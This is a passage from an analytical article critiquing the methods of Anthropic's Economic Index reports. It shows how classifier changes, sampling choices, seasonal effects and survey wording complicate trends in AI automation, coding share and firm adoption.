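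Automation still made up about three quarters of API records in November, with directive use alone at 64%. The automation share then "decreased sharply" in February, according to the March report. Businesses may have begun to work with Claude more collaboratively, but the arrival of so many Claude Code requests could have lowered the share even if no customer changed its habits. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) began publishing monthly results for the API separately from those for chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, and showed Claude Code on its own in several comparisons. This should make such changes in the mix easier to detect.

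### How many businesses use AI

Appel and colleagues cited the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey for how many businesses use AI, which API records can't show. The survey found that 9.7% of US firms used AI in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the survey data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a figure of 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026.

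The two figures come from different survey questions. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it only for advertising or bookkeeping could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, not to a surge in use. Under the new wording, adoption rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% less than a year later. The change in wording therefore accounts for about half of the apparent increase since August 2025.

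The survey also counts each firm once, whatever its size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data that by October 2026, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over six surveys.

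## How the methods changed and which trends survive

Anthropic changed its sample, its classifier or its categories in every report. Some of these changes are large enough to create or hide a trend. In the table, a dash marks missing information.

| Report | Sample | Products | Classifier | Filter and new measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 million conversations, December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kept only work-relevant conversations; O\*NET tasks, five modes |
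| March 2025 | 1 million conversations, 11 days in February and March 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Removed only conversations flagged for safety; bottom-up taxonomy, extended thinking |
| April 2025 | 500,000 interactions, 6–13 April 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro), Claude Code | — | Kept only coding; type of project |
| September 2025 | 1 million conversations and 1 million API records, 4–11 August 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro), API | Claude Sonnet 4 | Use by place, business use |
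| January 2026 | 1 million conversations and 1 million API records, 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max), API | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Economic primitives |
| March 2026 | 1 million conversations and 1 million API records, 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai, API (including Claude Code) | — | Newer occupation codes; users' experience, choice of model |
| June 2026 | Continuous, April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork, Claude Code, API | — | Type of output; survey linked to use |

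In March 2025 Anthropic stopped filtering for work-relevant conversations and removed only those its safety classifiers had flagged. It found that the two approaches gave similar results and that the new one left more data for the bottom-up taxonomy. But the switch also changed the denominator of every percentage. The old filter would probably have excluded a request for a dinner recipe, which could now count as a cook's task. Extra conversations of this kind should lower coding's share, so the new filter probably doesn't explain why that share rose in March.

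Anthropic also moved to a newer classifier in March because it scored better on the company's internal accuracy tests. The switch made later reports more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones, because correcting the old model's mistakes can look like a change in what people do.

### Did people hand over more of their work?

The best-known trend in the Index is that directive use on Claude.ai rose and then partly fell. The feedback loop figures in the table are the automation share minus the directive share.

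| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| Feedback loop | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Automation (both together) | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Neither | 3% | 4% | 3% |

The January 2025 column is the first report's sample, which Anthropic dates to December 2024 and January 2025. Its later charts label this sample "January". The first report's own figure for automation was 43%, apparently excluding conversations labelled "None".

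Appel and colleagues offered two main explanations for the jump in August. Better models may give people what they want at the first attempt, or people may have become more confident about delegating. If the rise came from models being able to do more tasks, the people who did those tasks may lose work. Workers who adapt well could earn more if it came from skill with AI. The researchers added that the mix of users might also have changed.

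Some of the apparent rise in automation since January came from a change of classifier. When Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, automation came to 45% instead of 49%, a difference equal to half of the rise. The researchers argued that the trend was still real. Directive use rose significantly even under the older model, and it rose in a wide range of occupational groups, so a change in the mix of tasks could not explain it.

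The rerun used the same model as the March 2025 report, but it can't be compared cleanly with January, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the conversations. Augmentation was 57% in March, so automation was 43% if that report, like the first, left out conversations that fit no mode. If about 4% of the August conversations also fit no mode under the older model, the August automation figure on the same basis is 45 ÷ 0.96, or about 47%. On these assumptions, automation rose by roughly four points in five months with the same classifier.

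In November automation fell back four points to 45%. In the January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Anthropic suggested that new features had encouraged people to collaborate with Claude, including file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude carries out a workflow. The shift appeared across many kinds of work and came mainly from task iteration. But Anthropic had changed the classifier again, and the fall is as large as the gap between the two classifiers in August. Anthropic called the effects of such changes modest. Researchers would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations to separate a change in users' behaviour from a change of classifier.

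Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but that the August figure had overstated its pace. The evidence for even this milder claim is thin, because automation was only four points higher in November than in January, and each of the three figures came from a different classifier. By February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again, according to the March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*.

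Anthropic has defined feedback loops more loosely since September 2025, which may also have moved some conversations from augmentation to automation. Its June 2026 example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That exchange looks like task iteration under the February 2025 definitions.

Chat figures also exclude any delegation that moves to other products. If 50 of 100 chat conversations are automation and people move 20 of those 50 to Claude Code, automation's share of chat falls from 50% to 37.5% (30 of the remaining 80), although people delegate as much as before.

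### Coding moves out of chat

Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of Claude.ai conversations in the first report, 39.6% in March 2025, 36.9% in August and 34% in November. The decline doesn't necessarily mean developers used Claude less, since Anthropic attributes part of it to coding work that moved from chat to Claude Code and the API. Coding's share can also fall when other uses grow faster, and education's share rose from 9% to 15% over the same period.

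The size of the decline is uncertain. Another chapter of the January 2026 report gives coding's share in November as 36%, without explaining the difference from 34%. The figure for February 2026 is 35%, but Anthropic noted in a footnote that it had switched from the 2010 to the 2019 version of the occupation codes. In the same report, it said that coding's share of Claude.ai had fallen 18% since August. That would take it from 36.9% to about 30%, so the 35% can't belong to the same series as the earlier figures and doesn't show that the decline stopped.

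Within coding, Appel and colleagues found that creating new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of use by August, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. They suggested that people spent less time on repairs because models had become more reliable. But 3.4 points of the 4.5-point rise in creation came from one O\*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which covers both kinds of work. Two near-duplicate tasks for modifying software to correct errors also moved in opposite directions, one from 2.5% to 3.8% and the other from 4.8% to 2.7%. This may only reflect a change in how Claude sorted conversations between them. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code gives better evidence that debugging declined, since sessions devoted to fixing code became much less common.

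A few changes are too large to attribute to the classifier. Searches of electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of use, about sixteenfold, after Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025.

In the first report, 36% of occupations had Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks. By the 2026 reports the figure was 49%, but it had become cumulative, also counting tasks that had appeared in earlier samples. A cumulative figure can rise even if people use Claude for no wider a range of tasks in any given week.

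### School holidays, weekends and advertising

Most of the samples cover a single week, and people's needs change with the time of year. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations. It fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break and by 5 points where term was under way. Holidays therefore explain much but not all of the decline. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% over the same months, as new users arrived, some through Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements.

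The longer rise in educational tasks is harder to explain by the academic calendar. Their share rose from 9.3% in the first sample to 11.0% in March and 12.7% in August, when many schools and universities are closed. It reached 15% in November, under a fourth classifier. Term dates may explain some of the last increase, but this upward trend in 2025 is better supported than the one in automation.

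The days sampled also affect the results. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample includes each day once, but the 11-day sample of March 2025 could not include every day equally often. If it had an unusually high share of working days, coding would have looked more common than in a normal week.

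### Separating autonomy from automation

The economic primitives of January 2026 address some of the weaknesses of the five modes. They measure a task's complexity, the skills involved, the purpose of use, Claude's autonomy and whether the task succeeded. Claude rates autonomy from 1 to 5. In the January report, Anthropic used translation to explain why it needed this measure. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task, so the request is directive, but Claude has little to decide.

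The two measures can move apart. Between November and February, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly, and so did the autonomy that users gave Claude.

Autonomy also helps show whether the gap between chat and Claude Code came only from people bringing different jobs to each, which the April 2025 study left open. In June 2026, Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher on Claude Code. About a third of the difference came from the mix of outputs, such as more apps and fewer explanations, and the rest came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

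Autonomy was still 0.26 points higher on Claude Code when both products used Sonnet models, so more capable models don't fully explain the gap. People's choice of tool may account for part of it.

### How Anthropic checked the primitives

Anthropic tried several versions of each new question it asked Claude. For Claude.ai, it compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations from users who had sent feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It revised or dropped the questions that worked badly and kept nine new classifiers. For task success, a simple question agreed with human ratings better than a complex one. Asking Claude to reason before answering helped substantially only with measuring autonomy, the time a person would need alone, and the time needed with AI.

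Outside data give some support to Claude's estimates. Its time estimates correlate with the time people spent on software engineering tasks. Its estimates of the education needed to understand users' prompts are higher for occupations where more workers have a bachelor's degree.

Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for these measures. They can show that software requests are usually harder than requests about personal life, but the estimate that an average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours is much less reliable.

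Another weakness of the task success measure is that Claude judges its own work, and it may overlook an error for the same reason it made the error. Claude also can't see what happens after a conversation ends. If a user stops typing, Claude may not be able to tell whether they were satisfied or gave up.

Claude judged that 67% of Claude.ai conversations succeeded in November 2025, compared with 49% of API records. Anthropic suggested that the rate was higher on Claude.ai because people can correct Claude during a conversation. The difference could also arise because a single API record may cover only part of a longer job. Comparisons within one product avoid this problem, and in those, success fell as tasks became longer. Anthropic also sees this pattern in benchmarks of how long a task AI can complete.

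### Are experienced users better at using Claude?

In the March 2026 report, Anthropic used the success measure to study whether people improve with practice. It compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and added controls in stages:

| Comparison | Experienced users' advantage in success |
|---|---|
| No controls | About 5 percentage points |
| Same O\*NET task and same cluster of requests | About 3 points |
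| Also the same model, purpose of use and country | About 4 points |

The second row is the most informative because it compares experienced and newer users on the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a particular company. Experienced users might succeed more often because they bring Claude easier work, but they still have an advantage of about three percentage points in this comparison. Task choice therefore explains some of the original difference, but less than half. In its summary, Anthropic described the advantage as a 10% higher success rate. On an average rate of about 67%, that would be six or seven percentage points, more than any of the three estimates.

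Anthropic called the results consistent with learning by doing, but they don't establish it, because the study compares different people at one time and doesn't follow anyone as they gain experience. Early users may have been more technical from the start. People who got poor results may also have left, so that the experienced group contains mostly those for whom Claude worked. Anthropic acknowledged both possibilities.

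Claude also judges whether it met users' goals. If experienced users state those goals more clearly, Claude may be more likely to conclude that it met them, even if the work is no better. To test whether people learn to use Claude better, researchers could follow the same users over time and have someone other than Claude assess the results.

The study also counts against one explanation of the August 2025 jump in directive use. Appel and colleagues had suggested that people delegate more as their confidence grows, but experienced users delegated less than newer ones. An influx of new users could therefore raise the directive share even if no one changed their habits. Anthropic's data can't show whether this happened in August.

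### Outputs, monthly data and a survey

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and monthly results, another break in method from the earlier reports. Continuous sampling makes seasonal effects visible: tax-related conversations in the US were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Once the series covers more than a year, researchers will be able to compare a month with the same month of the year before.

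Anthropic also began to label what each conversation produces, using more than 30 categories. It found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. These labels don't depend on O\*NET, so Claude can record that a conversation produced a report without matching the work to an occupation.

The Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, asks users about their jobs and expectations. Anthropic used its privacy-preserving system to link the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions, excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. The results describe fairly regular Claude users who chose to answer, and Anthropic doesn't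 present them as representative of the population.

Managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things. The Index's older figures for an occupation are therefore a poor guide to how people in that occupation use Claude.

Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasm for AI leads people both to delegate and to expect good results. People who delegated heavily reported learning as much as other users, but people may not notice their own skills fading.

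Women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation. A change in the proportion of women among Claude's users could therefore shift the overall automation share.

### What outside researchers do with the data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of US payroll records, found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It used the Index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude (automation) from those in which they mostly work with it (augmentation). The decline was concentrated where automation was more common. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now tracks these labour market outcomes every month with data from the payroll company ADP.

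The study came out before the September 2025 report, so neither the August jump nor the switch to Claude Sonnet 4 affected it. A new classifier would in any case matter less for ranking occupations than for measuring trends. If it raised the automation share by four points in every occupation, the ranking would stay the same. It would distort the ranking only if it changed the share much more in some occupations than in others.

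A bigger difficulty is that the Index doesn't show who is using Claude. A high directive share for translators' tasks may come from people who would otherwise have hired a translator, or from people who would have done without a translation. Only the first kind of use could take work away from translators.

Anthropic's measure of how exposed jobs are to AI also depends on the labels. In its work on labour market impacts, Anthropic rated a job as more exposed if its tasks were common in the Index and if people performed them in relatively automated ways or through the API. The June survey offers a partial check, since people in occupations with higher exposure scores also reported that AI could do more of their work. However, the respondents were all Claude users, so the survey provides little evidence about workers who don't use it.

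According to the January 2026 report, researchers at Microsoft also found one of the Index's geographic patterns, in which AI use for school is associated with lower national income and AI use for leisure with higher income. This makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to Claude's users. The Microsoft finding is about why people use AI, so it doesn't test the division between automation and augmentation that the employment research relies on.
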